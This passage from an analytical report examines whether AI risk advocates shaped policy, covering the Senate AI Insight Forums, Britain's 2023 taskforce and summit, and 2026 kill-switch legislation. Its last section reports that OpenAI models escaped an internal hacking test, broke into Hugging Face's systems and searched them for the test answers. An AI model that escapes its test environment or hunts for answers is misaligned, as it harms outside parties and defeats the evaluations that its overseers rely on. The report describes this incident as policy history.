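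Commissions' counts of their successes can also overlap. ExecutiveGov reported that the NSCAI, the Solarium Commission and a third commission jointly asked Congress for measures to recruit people with digital skills. If Congress agreed, each commission could truthfully count the same measures as a success.

### The Super Intelligence Force's report

Most investigators start after a report has become famous, when its authors have forgotten details and websites have changed. A report now in preparation gives them a chance to start earlier. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, held its first formal meeting on 15 October 2026. It agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The subjects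 are

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure,
- biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and
- "model control and accountability".

The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending on about 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the Force has no statutory authority. Other officials would have to carry out whatever it recommends, so an investigator should trace adoption through the agencies and Congress.

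The most urgent thing to record is that the government assigned work on incident reporting on 15 October, before the science advisers had written anything. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that, at a meeting that day, the Force gave Emil Michael, one of its leaders, the job of setting up a system for AI companies to report incidents. If the science advisers recommend incident reporting in February, advocates who had asked for it will be tempted to claim a success. Advocates could still have influenced the Force's decision, but the evidence for that would have to date from before the meeting.

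Outside proposals need dated copies for the same reason. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* appeared on 7 October, early enough to have affected the choice of subjects. Vinh Nguyen, who wrote it, is a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and may have had other ways to reach the people involved. Wasinger and Yang (2026) wrote *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* after the Force had chosen its subjects, so their article could affect only what the report contains.

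An investigator should also save the charter and the wording of the request to the advisers, and list everyone who drafts or reviews the report, with their recent employers and funders. The list should cover ties to industry as well as to AI safety. For example, Scott Kupor, another of the Force's leaders, was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has donated to the super PAC Leading the Future. The investigator can already ask the agencies for calendars, submissions and successive drafts.

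An investigator can also list which recommendations would be surprising. Almost any panel would call for stronger cyber defences. A proposal for compulsory licences would be much less expected because, according to a White House account that Stan cites, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. If such a proposal appeared in the final report but not in an early draft, and a single outside group had pressed for it in between, the investigator would have a good lead.

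## The Senate AI Insight Forums and the 2024 roadmap

In June 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, announced a set of aims for AI called the SAFE Innovation Framework. He argued that ordinary committee hearings could not keep up with the technology, and promised private "AI Insight Forums" at which senators would hear from invited experts. Schumer, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young hosted nine forums between 13 September and 6 December 2023. On 15 May 2024 the four senators published a 31-page "roadmap" for AI legislation.

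An investigator can compare the guest lists and many of the written statements with the final roadmap, but the forums have no public transcript, and the hosts did not publish drafts.

### Nine closed meetings

The numbers in this table come from the appendix to the roadmap by the four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group.

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests listed |
|---|---|---|
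| 13 September | General introduction | 31 |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 1 November | The workforce | 15 |
| 1 November | High-impact uses, such as lending and health care | 16 |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 29 November | Transparency, explainability and copyright | 19 |
| 6 December | Long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
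| 6 December | National security | 21 |

The senators' statement that more than 150 experts took part is safe, but exact totals differ. Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, gave the number as 165, which is also the sum of the lists that Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, compiled for Tech Policy Press. The senators' appendix has 174 entries because it lists 31 guests for the opening forum, where Miller counted 22. The longer list includes several pairs from one organisation, such as Mark Zuckerberg and Nick Clegg of Meta, so it may include people who accompanied the main guests. Both totals count places at the forums. Five people appear twice in the appendix, so it names 169 different people.

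The two lists also name different people for some organizations. For the Service Employees International Union, Miller listed Janelle Jones and the senators listed Alvin Velazquez. For the American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, Miller listed Linda Lipsen and the senators listed Sean Domnick. Perhaps a colleague stood in at short notice, but a map based on the wrong list would put someone in a meeting they did not attend.

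The opening forum attracted the most attention because its guests included Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Bill Gates. The appendix also lists the heads of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and of several civil rights groups, although Lazzaro wrote that the senators had invited only powerful technology executives. Miller counted 108 guests across the first six forums, of whom 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including unions and think tanks) and 14 from universities. Technology and defence companies had a much larger share of the places at the last forum, where the 21 guests included representatives of one union and two civil liberties groups.

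Few AI risk thinkers attended the forums. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute attended the one on innovation. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell attended the one on doomsday scenarios. These four make up about 2% of the 174 entries. Including Anthropic's co-founders and CSET's staff would double the number, but it would still be small.

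An invitation also did not guarantee much time to speak. The forum on high-impact uses gave 16 guests two hours, or seven and a half minutes each if no senator spoke. Several people in the room told Tech Policy Press that Hoan Ton-That, who ran the facial recognition company Clearview AI, spoke for a notable share of that time. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, wanted to say more about discrimination in banking but ran out of time.

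The hosts closed the forums to the press and the public. More than 65 senators came to the opening forum but could not ask questions. Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". Mike Capps, a software executive who attended the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that the privacy had helped because nobody was trying to produce a partisan moment for television. Capps also saw about 80 congressional staff taking notes. These staff may matter more than the senators for tracing influence, since staff usually do much of the drafting and three of the four hosts had Horizon fellows in their offices.

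### The forum on doomsday scenarios

The list of subjects Schumer announced in June 2023 already included "guarding against doomsday scenarios," so the guests at the eighth forum in December can't have put catastrophic risk on his agenda by what they said there. Some of them may have done so earlier by other means.

The guests disagreed sharply. Bourgon, Bengio and Russell thought that advanced AI might escape human control. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI represented companies building it, and Huey-Meei Chang, a specialist on Chinese technology, came from CSET. The sceptics included Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, and Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Ng called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*,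 Omaar urged policymakers to be wary of grand but uncertain claims, since people have often feared that a new technology would destroy humanity. Others, including Okezue Bell of the youth group Fidutam, wanted to start with present harms such as discrimination and disinformation, which they thought could grow into larger ones.

Schumer began by asking all 17 guests for their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the probabilities they gave to a disastrous and a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They had 30 seconds each. Only some of the answers are public:

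- Bourgon gave a figure in the double digits, but thought it pointless to be more exact because any such probability was unacceptably high.
- Omaar put the risk at about the same level as other hypothetical, unproven dangers, and mentioned the fear that physicists might create a black hole in a particle accelerator.
- Russell rejected the question. In his view, doom is a matter for decision, and people should not try to forecast it like the weather.
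- A number of guests said zero, according to Russell.

Russell told Miller that the zeros coincided "almost perfectly with the people who have a financial interest in the matter". Six of the guests worked for or invested in AI or robotics companies, but nobody outside the room can check the pattern without a full record of the answers. If Russell is right, money may have shaped beliefs, or people who think AI is safe may be more willing to invest in it. Statements those guests made before they had money at stake would help to separate the two explanations. Not everyone with a financial interest puts the risk at zero. Bengio (2023) pointed out in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that even leading developers admit that AI could do extreme harm.

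Omaar also described a discussion of whether companies used alarm about AI to get rules that would keep out competitors. Guests told Tech Policy Press that attendees quickly rejected the idea.

Miller listed only two senators besides the hosts who attended any part of this forum, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla. Far fewer senators therefore attended than at the opening forum, though there were more staff and guests than usual. In the roadmap, the hosts wrote that participants differed greatly in their concern about catastrophe but mostly agreed that more research was needed. Because the roadmap was meant to collect areas of consensus, a proposal that Ng or Casado would oppose had little chance of getting in, even if some senators found it persuasive.

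### How attendance produces false centres

A network map that links everyone who attended the same forum has 136 ties from the eighth forum and 210 from the ninth. Bourgon's ties to Ng and Russell look the same on it, although Ng had come to argue the opposite case. The dispute over the number of guests at the opening forum also matters much more in a network than in a headcount, because 22 guests produce 231 ties, while 31 produce 465.

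Repeat guests cause another distortion. Miller reported that only two people, including Eric Schmidt, attended more than one forum, but the senators' lists contain five repeat guests: Schmidt, Alex Karp of Palantir, Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association, Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO and Ylli Bajraktari, who runs Schmidt's think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project. The table lists their betweenness.

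| Person | Forums attended | Betweenness among guests | With the four hosts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajraktari | 2 | 1,728 | 120 |
| Ballantyne | 2 | 1,088 | 64 |
| Schmidt, Karp and Fanning, each | 2 | 384 | 72 |
| Any other guest | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each host | 9 | – | 3,027 |

Anyone who attended only one forum scores zero, because all the people they met there had also met one another. Bajraktari scores high because his two invitations connect two groups of guests that nobody else connects. Ballantyne is likewise the only link between the other guests at the doomsday forum and the rest of the network, but that is little reason to think a union official carried MIRI's ideas to Palantir. If the hosts are included, they score highest because they attended every forum. They also sent the invitations, so the network mainly reflects their choices.

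### Comparing requests with the text

The written statements are better evidence than attendance because they contain specific requests. Bourgon (2023) explained in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that guests could submit up to five pages before the event. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists statements from 15 of the 17 guests. CSET and the AFL-CIO are missing, so an investigator who wants to credit CSET with part of the roadmap has no written request from this forum to start from.

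In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that existing systems posed no existential threat, but that building AI smarter than people before learning how to control it would most likely lead to human extinction. He wanted a new federal office with the power to license the most advanced AI development. In the meantime, the government could require companies to test for dangerous capabilities. Bourgon noted that Biden's executive order required companies to report test results but was unclear about whether they had to run the tests, so a company could avoid an awkward report by not testing.

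Bengio proposed that developers prove a potentially catastrophic system safe before fully training it, just as drug companies must prove a medicine safe. He also wanted a switch that would let a regulator permanently turn off a dangerous system. For related ideas, he linked to a RAND testimony and a list of policy proposals from Open Philanthropy. The links connect what the senators received to earlier work, but they don't show that Bengio got his proposals from either source.

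Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, also proposed putting the burden of proof on developers, as with nuclear power and aviation. At a minimum, developers would have to show that their systems would not copy themselves, break into other computers, reveal national security secrets or defame real people.

A researcher can compare such requests with the roadmap by labelling each one "adopted" if the senators endorsed its substance, "weakened" if they took up the subject but asked for less, and "absent" if they left it out. The sample below has four requests from each of four groups. The safety requests come from written statements. Most of the others come from what participants or their organisations told Tech Policy Press or wrote in public. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that promotes open access to technology, described its request in a press release.

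| Group | Request | Code | What the senators wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | License the most advanced AI development (Bourgon) | Absent | – |
| Safety | Make developers prove safety before release (Russell) | Weakened | Companies should not release systems that fail industry standards |
| Safety | Require tests for dangerous capabilities (Bourgon) | Weakened | Committees should work out when to require tests before deployment |
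| Safety | Spend more on enforcing chip export controls (Bourgon) | Adopted | Fund the staff and computer systems of the export control bureau |
| Industry | Spend more on AI research (several companies) | Adopted | Reach $32 billion a year |
| Industry | Make the Pentagon a better customer (technology firms) | Adopted | Streamline federal purchasing of AI that meets standards |
| Industry | Write rules for specific applications (Abridge, a health AI company) | Weakened | Case-by-case rules for risky uses, but also a general risk regime |
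| Industry | Ban deceptive AI content about candidates in political ads (Microsoft) | Weakened | Companies should adopt protections themselves |
| Labour | Give workers a voice in how AI is used (UNITE HERE) | Adopted | Consult unions and other groups |
| Labour | Create a federal right in one's voice and likeness (SAG-AFTRA) | Weakened | Committees should consider whether a law is needed |
| Labour | Guarantee nurses' right to bargain over AI (National Nurses United) | Absent | – |
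| Labour | Ban abusive surveillance at work (Communications Workers of America) | Absent | – |
| Civil rights and consumers | Pass a comprehensive privacy law (Public Knowledge) | Adopted | Supported, including limits on data collection |
| Civil rights and consumers | Test AI tools before and after deployment (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law) | Weakened | Requirements for high-risk uses "if necessary" |
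| Civil rights and consumers | Set enforceable civil liberties safeguards for national security AI (ACLU) | Absent | – |
| Civil rights and consumers | Create a task force to monitor voter suppression by AI (National Coalition on Black Civic Participation) | Absent | – |

Industry did best in this sample, with two requests adopted and none missing. But the sample is meant to illustrate the method and is too small to rank the groups. The number of missing safety requests would rise from one to four if the sample included Bourgon's proposed register of advanced chips, his international pact against smarter-than-human AI and Bengio's off-switch.

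Careful coders could also disagree about how to label a request. UNITE HERE, which represents hospitality workers, told Tech Policy Press that union representation was the best and perhaps the only way to include workers' voices. A strict coder would mark its request as weakened, because the senators supported consultation but not bargaining. The label "adopted" is also generous in every case, since the senators only encouraged colleagues to act.

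The codes measure preference attainment, so they cannot show who caused a match. For example, a House committee had approved a comprehensive privacy bill with bipartisan support in 2022, so senators didn't need Public Knowledge to tell them about the idea. The passage on voice and likeness is a more promising lead. The senators added that any law should be "consistent with First Amendment principles", and the Motion Picture Association had asked for stronger free-speech protections in the bill that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported. Those words alone are not good evidence of the studios' influence, since any Senate lawyer might have added them, but a draft without them, followed by a message from the studios, would be.

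### What the senators wrote about AGI

The roadmap's passages on AGI are in the chapter on national security, not the one on AI risks. The senators wrote that "there is not widespread agreement on the definition of AGI". They asked committees to define AGI better with experts' help, estimate how likely and how dangerous it would be, and develop a policy based on the answers. They also wanted the intelligence agencies to keep watching rivals' progress towards AGI. Elsewhere they recommended considering rules that covered "short-, medium-, and long-term risks".

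MIRI mainly argued that the danger was already clear enough to justify stopping some development. The senators treated both the existence and the size of the danger as open questions, so the roadmap is better evidence that AI risk thinkers had gained attention than that they had changed the decision. Schumer chose the subject before the forums began, so even the attention may have had other sources.

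Guests had suggested several criteria for deciding which models to regulate, including the computing power used in training and the purpose of the system. The senators preferred to look at what a model can do, but said committees could explore indirect measures where tests could not measure that well enough. Bengio had recommended computing power as an indirect measure because developers often don't know a system's properties before they build it. The senators' openness to indirect measures may reflect his argument in a small way, but the executive order had already used computing power in the same way.

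Some of the roadmap's language was stronger. The senators asked committees to work out when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does nuclear weapons data. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, objected that such provisions responded to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". Many civil rights groups complained instead that the roadmap was too timid.

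### Where the $32 billion came from

The funding target has the clearest origin of anything in the roadmap, because the senators credited it to the NSCAI's final report. In their summary of the second forum, they wrote that all attendees supported spending at least what the commission had recommended: $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026.

The figure could have reached the roadmap through people as well as documents. Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, attended that forum, and Schmidt, its former chair, attended two others. Schumer previewed the roadmap at an event hosted by their think tank, according to *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024). So the commission clearly influenced the wording, but it is less clear that it influenced the decision to ask for a large sum. Alexandra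 Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who was at the second forum, said that Schumer seemed to see the series as AI's version of the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that authorised large sums for research. He may already have wanted a big programme and found a respectable number for it in the commission's report.

### Reactions and the charge of stalling

In *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected about 20 responses to the roadmap. Companies and industry groups were generally pleased, while most civil society groups were disappointed or angry. Of the nine respondents who had attended a forum, five were mainly critical, two had mixed views, and two, Omaar and IBM's chief executive Arvind Krishna, were favourable. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at the second forum, complained that the senators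 wanted to fund narrow technical research although participant after participant had asked for work on AI's effects on society. Most of the nine did not recognise their advice in the roadmap, so their invitations alone do not show that they influenced it.

Spencer Overton, a law professor, pointed out that the word "bias" appeared only three times in the roadmap, twice in the appendix. That count can mislead, because the senators also discussed discrimination and civil rights law in other terms. Overton's complaint that the language was weak is better supported. On unequal effects between groups, the senators acknowledged that "some have concerns" and encouraged committees to explore the question.

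Critics published their own alternative, a "shadow report", on 20 May 2024. EPIC (2024) described it as the work of 53 organisations and advocates, with 206 sources. Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), as the report was titled, made demands under eleven headings, none of which was catastrophic risk: racial justice, immigration, accountability, labour, privacy, competition, consumers, democracy, industrial policy, poverty and climate change.

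The coalition argued that an industry-driven process had led to an industry-friendly result. It cited the $64 million that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had spent on federal lobbying in a year, and the more than $780,000 that Schumer had received from the technology sector. These sums show that the companies could afford access, but the lobbying total covers every subject, not just AI. The report also put the industry's share of forum participants at 41%, which matches Miller's count of 44 out of 108 after six forums.

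Some of the coalition's other claims went too far. Its report described the $32 billion as a pledge, although the four senators could only urge Congress to spend it. The report also said that AI's effects on the environment were "entirely left out of the conversation", but Miller listed environmental risks among the subjects of the fourth forum, and the senators recommended that the government collect data on data centres' energy use.

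Kak and Myers West, who led the AI Now Institute, made the most serious accusation, that the forums "functioned as a stalling tactic" that diverted momentum for regulation into a closed process. They wanted companies to show that their products were safe before releasing them, which is nearly the same demand as Russell's. If Congress ever passes such a rule, AI ethics groups and AI risk thinkers could both say they asked for it early.

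The senators had made most of their defence before the accusation came. They wrote in the roadmap that the forums were meant to complement committee hearings, that they had invited every senator, and that private meetings allowed "unvarnished discussion" between people who seldom talked to one another. Shortly before publication, Schumer said that the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan" and that committees would write separate bills. He added that innovation was his "North Star", but that the forums had established broad agreement that safeguards were necessary.

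The forums delayed legislation only if Congress would have acted sooner without them. Schumer's critics have some support, since he controlled which bills reached the Senate floor and had promised in November 2023 that legislation would come within months. But committees kept working during the series. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley held an AI hearing the day before the first forum, and two other senators introduced a bill on labelling AI content on the day of the second. Congress also passed little AI legislation in the months after the roadmap, when the forums had ended, which suggests that party divisions or industry opposition would have slowed it anyway. Showing deliberate stalling would require something like a message from Schumer's staff asking a committee to hold back a bill that was ready for a vote.

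### What became law

The closest match in later law is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The roadmap had supported considering such legislation, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, one of the act's two main sponsors, had attended parts of several forums. But Klobuchar had introduced a bill on such images in early 2023, before the forums, and her co-sponsor, Ted Cruz, presented the new act alongside teenage victims. The victims' stories explain the act at least as well as the roadmap does.

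The senators also mentioned six Senate bills by number, including one to establish a permanent national computing resource for AI researchers. None of the six passed as a separate bill before that Congress ended in January 2025, though parts of such bills sometimes pass inside larger ones. That Congress did not pass the comprehensive privacy law either, and lawmakers never provided the $32 billion. The three election bills that a Senate committee took up on the day the roadmap came out did not become law before the 2024 election. A request coded as "adopted" in the roadmap was therefore unlikely to become law soon.

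### The same arguments in public hearings

Public hearings from the same period help show what the closed format changed. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then grouped passages into themes. The recurring ideas were that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American AI promotes American values. Leach concluded that industry witnesses promoted these ideas and senators adopted them.

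Some of the evidence fits this well. In the first hearing, Altman hoped that AI would one day help to cure cancer, and said that existing systems could not yet do so. In the second, Blumenthal spoke of curing cancer as one of AI's "enormously productive uses", without that qualification. But the timing of other examples does not fit. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive saying in the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. Booker had already used it in the first hearing, so he can't have picked it up from that testimony. Schumer mentioned China or its government and investors eight times in his short opening remarks at the ninth forum, before the guests had spoken. Senators may have brought some of these ideas with them, or taken them from earlier conversations with industry.

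Industry's share of the hearing witnesses depends on how they are classified. Leach counts ten of 16 participants as industry in the text, but the accompanying table lists 21 people, eight of them classed only as technology industry. Those eight make up 38%, close to the 41% critics reported for the forums. By this measure, companies were not obviously more dominant in the private forums than in the public hearings.

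Seven of the 21 witnesses, including Altman, Bengio and Russell, also attended a forum. Russell's statement for the doomsday forum draws on his public testimony to the subcommittee on 25 July 2023. If a senator changed position on AI risk that autumn, the July hearing could explain the change just as well as the closed meeting in December, and the hearing at least has a transcript to check.

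## Events that moved thinkers and governments at the same time

By the time Russell testified in July 2023, he and the senators had all been watching ChatGPT spread for nearly eight months. If they had grown more worried about AI, the chatbot could explain it without anyone having persuaded anyone else. An event like this is a common shock: it moves thinkers and governments at once, and so makes one look like the cause of the other. In a diagram where arrows mean "causes", it looks like this:

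advocacy ← event → official action

Advocacy and official action will tend to occur together even if the advocacy didn't cause the action, so finding them together isn't enough to show influence.

Suppose an investigator studies 100 months in an invented country, 20 of which contain an alarming AI event. Advocates publish an open letter in 16 of the 20 alarming months and 8 of the 80 quiet ones, but nobody in the government reads the letters. The government announces a new AI policy in 10 of the alarming months and 10 of the quiet ones.

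| | Months with a letter | Government acted | Months without a letter | Government acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming months | 16 | 8 (50%) | 4 | 2 (50%) |
| Quiet months | 8 | 1 (12.5%) | 72 | 9 (12.5%) |
| All months | 24 | 9 (38%) | 76 | 11 (14%) |

Over the whole period, the government is more than twice as likely to act in a month with a letter as in a month without one. This difference disappears when the investigator compares alarming months only with other alarming months, and quiet months only with other quiet months.

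This correction can also remove some of the advocates' own influence, because they affect how alarming an event seems. If a letter worked by frightening officials, comparing only equally frightened officials will remove the letter's effect along with the event's. It is safer to measure the event by something advocates could not change, such as a product's release date.

### Britain and the United States in 2023

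| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 13 March 2023 | The British government announces a taskforce on foundation models |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes the "pause letter" |
| 29 March | A British white paper proposes to rely on existing regulators |
| 24 April | The taskforce gets an initial £100 million |
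| 4 May | The heads of four AI companies meet officials at the White House |
| 24 May | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic meet Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in Downing Street |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a global summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | The investor Ian Hogarth becomes chair of the taskforce |
| 26 October | Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute |
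| 30 October | President Biden signs the executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November | Britain hosts the summit at Bletchley Park |

The pause letter called for a six-month moratorium on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but *What open letters have been written about AI safety* notes that companies ignored it. The extinction statement was a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and it proposed no policy.

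ChatGPT and GPT-4 are enough to explain why the American and British governments called in the heads of AI companies within three weeks of each other, but not what either government did next. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei attended both meetings, so they could have carried the same ideas to Washington and London. Downing Street may also have just copied the White House.

### Which British decisions need AI risk thinkers to explain them?

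ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) reports that policymakers were "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit, soon after the extinction statement. The dates support a more complicated account than the statement producing the summit, and that account differs from decision to decision.

| British decision | What the dates show | Most likely source |
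|---|---|---|
| Create a taskforce | Came before GPT-4, both letters and the Downing Street meeting | ChatGPT and existing industrial policy |
| Pass no new AI law for now | In the March white paper; Sunak repeated in October that he would not rush to regulate | Existing policy |
| Obtain early access to companies' models | Sunak announced it on 12 June, after meeting the three companies that agreed to it | Contact with companies |
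| Hold a summit | Two weeks after the meeting, eight days after the extinction statement | The shock explains some international response; the dates cannot separate companies from thinkers |
| Turn the taskforce towards extreme risks | Between April and September | Probably AI risk thinkers, directly or through advisers and companies |
| Press other countries to acknowledge catastrophic harm | In October, before the summit | British officials, with AI risk thinkers a plausible earlier source |

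The official account of the Downing Street meeting listed "existential threats" among the subjects discussed. The extinction statement appeared six days later, so it can't have introduced the idea to Sunak. The three company heads might have done so, or officials might have raised it themselves. All three company heads then signed the statement, so it is hard to treat it as pressure from AI risk thinkers alone.

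The taskforce is the best case for tracing influence because its purpose changed. In the spring the government wanted it to build Britain's own capability in foundation models and encourage their safe use. By September it was the Frontier AI Taskforce and was studying the dangers of the most advanced systems. It later became the AI Safety Institute.

Reporters looked to Sunak's advisers for an explanation. Laurie Clarke's report in Politico ran under a headline about "Silicon Valley doomers" shaping Sunak's plans. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, which argues that concern about existential risk crowded out action on present harms in 2023, cites her report. Hogarth partly fits the headline's description. In April 2023 he called for a slower race to "God-like AI" in a *Financial Times* essay. But he had also invested in AI companies, including Anthropic,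 so his appointment could also count as contact with industry.

Matt Clifford, who advised Sunak on the taskforce and helped prepare the summit, had co-founded a company that invests in start-ups. In September the taskforce named a seven-member advisory board. It included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, but also three senior national security officials, who had their own reasons to care about biological weapons and cyberattacks.

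When the government announced Hogarth's appointment in June, it had already made safety research a main focus of the taskforce for the coming months, so the change of purpose may not have been his doing, though he is an obvious person to credit. His essay might have influenced that decision, or officials might have chosen him because they had already made it. Drafts of the taskforce's terms from April to June would help settle this, especially if they showed who added safety research and what that person had recently read.

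Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak wanted other countries to recognise that AI could do "catastrophic harm". The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union agreed at the summit mentions the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This shows that Britain influenced the declaration's wording, but not who had influenced Britain. The declaration did not use the word "extinction" or require anyone to slow down.

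Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) declared that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". It pointed to the speed of the change and to the billionaires who had funded groups concerned with existential risk. The speed is weak evidence of capture, since ChatGPT had turned everyone's attention to AI. The funding helps to explain why these groups had ideas and staff ready, but the government rejected a pause and put off legislation, which is hard to reconcile with "captured". AI risk thinkers probably influenced what British officials studied more than what companies were required to do.

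### July 2026: two bills and a letter

In July 2026 the events took days instead of months. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, recovered records of about 17,600 actions that intruding AI agents took from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken in during an internal test of their hacking skills. They had escaped from the test environment and searched Hugging Face's systems for the test answers.

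Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed on 28 July.

The sponsors encouraged people to see the bill as a response to the break-in. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), cites OpenAI's model as proof that the danger "is no longer theoretical". But the posted draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is stamped "July 13, 2026 (1:07 p.m.)", three days before the public knew of any break-in and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. The draft is 15 pages long,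 so work on it presumably began even earlier. Wang is therefore wrong to say that Lieu drafted it in direct response to the incident.

The headline of Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) is also wrong, but in the other direction, because the bill was only a draft at that point. The article itself gives the correct dates. The bill was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July.

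The draft's content also suggests that it was not written with this break-in in mind. It defines a "covered incident" as one that happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were in a structured test when they escaped. A lawyer could argue that the test ended once they reached another company's computers, but someone writing a bill in response to the break-in would hardly have left that open.

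An earlier shock explains the bill better. In June the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of their hacking abilities, an action that Lieu's office called awkward. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* dates the shutdown to 12 June, a month before the stamped draft. The bill would give the government a power designed for such cases, with deadlines for appeals and a report to Congress. The June events could have made the need for such a power obvious to legislators without help from AI risk thinkers.

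Still, advocates were involved by the day of the announcement. Lieu's office published supporting statements from five organisations, including ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Network. The network's president, Mark Beall, co-wrote Gladstone AI's action plan. None of the five statements mentions the break-in. In one, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praises the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question", which is odd wording two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The groups may well have seen the bill and written their endorsements before 21 July. That would make it more likely that they had a chance to suggest changes, though it wouldn't show that they did.

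The FRONTIER Act, the other bill introduced on 23 July, has a clearer history. It would require audits and incident reports from the largest developers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it turns one part of a draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had already released into legislation. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the draft came out less than two months before the Kill Switch Act and that Moran had introduced a separate bill on incident reporting in June.

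In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), one sponsor, Erin Houchin, cites the break-in as a reason to pass the bill. Another, Scott Peters, credits researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the first draft. Peters's remark is more useful for tracing influence, because an investigator can compare the two versions and ask who requested each change.

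The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came five days after both bills, so it cannot have caused their introduction. It doesn't mention the break-in. It is about AI systems that automate AI research, and it warns that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic had made nearly the same argument in June. The company itself linked the letter to that research.

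The break-in may nevertheless have prompted more people to sign the letter. One OpenAI employee wrote that "recent events" had shown the need for more work on alignment. But a count in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* suggests that the break-in was not the main reason people signed. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI, where the incident had happened. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic may attract people who already hold such views.

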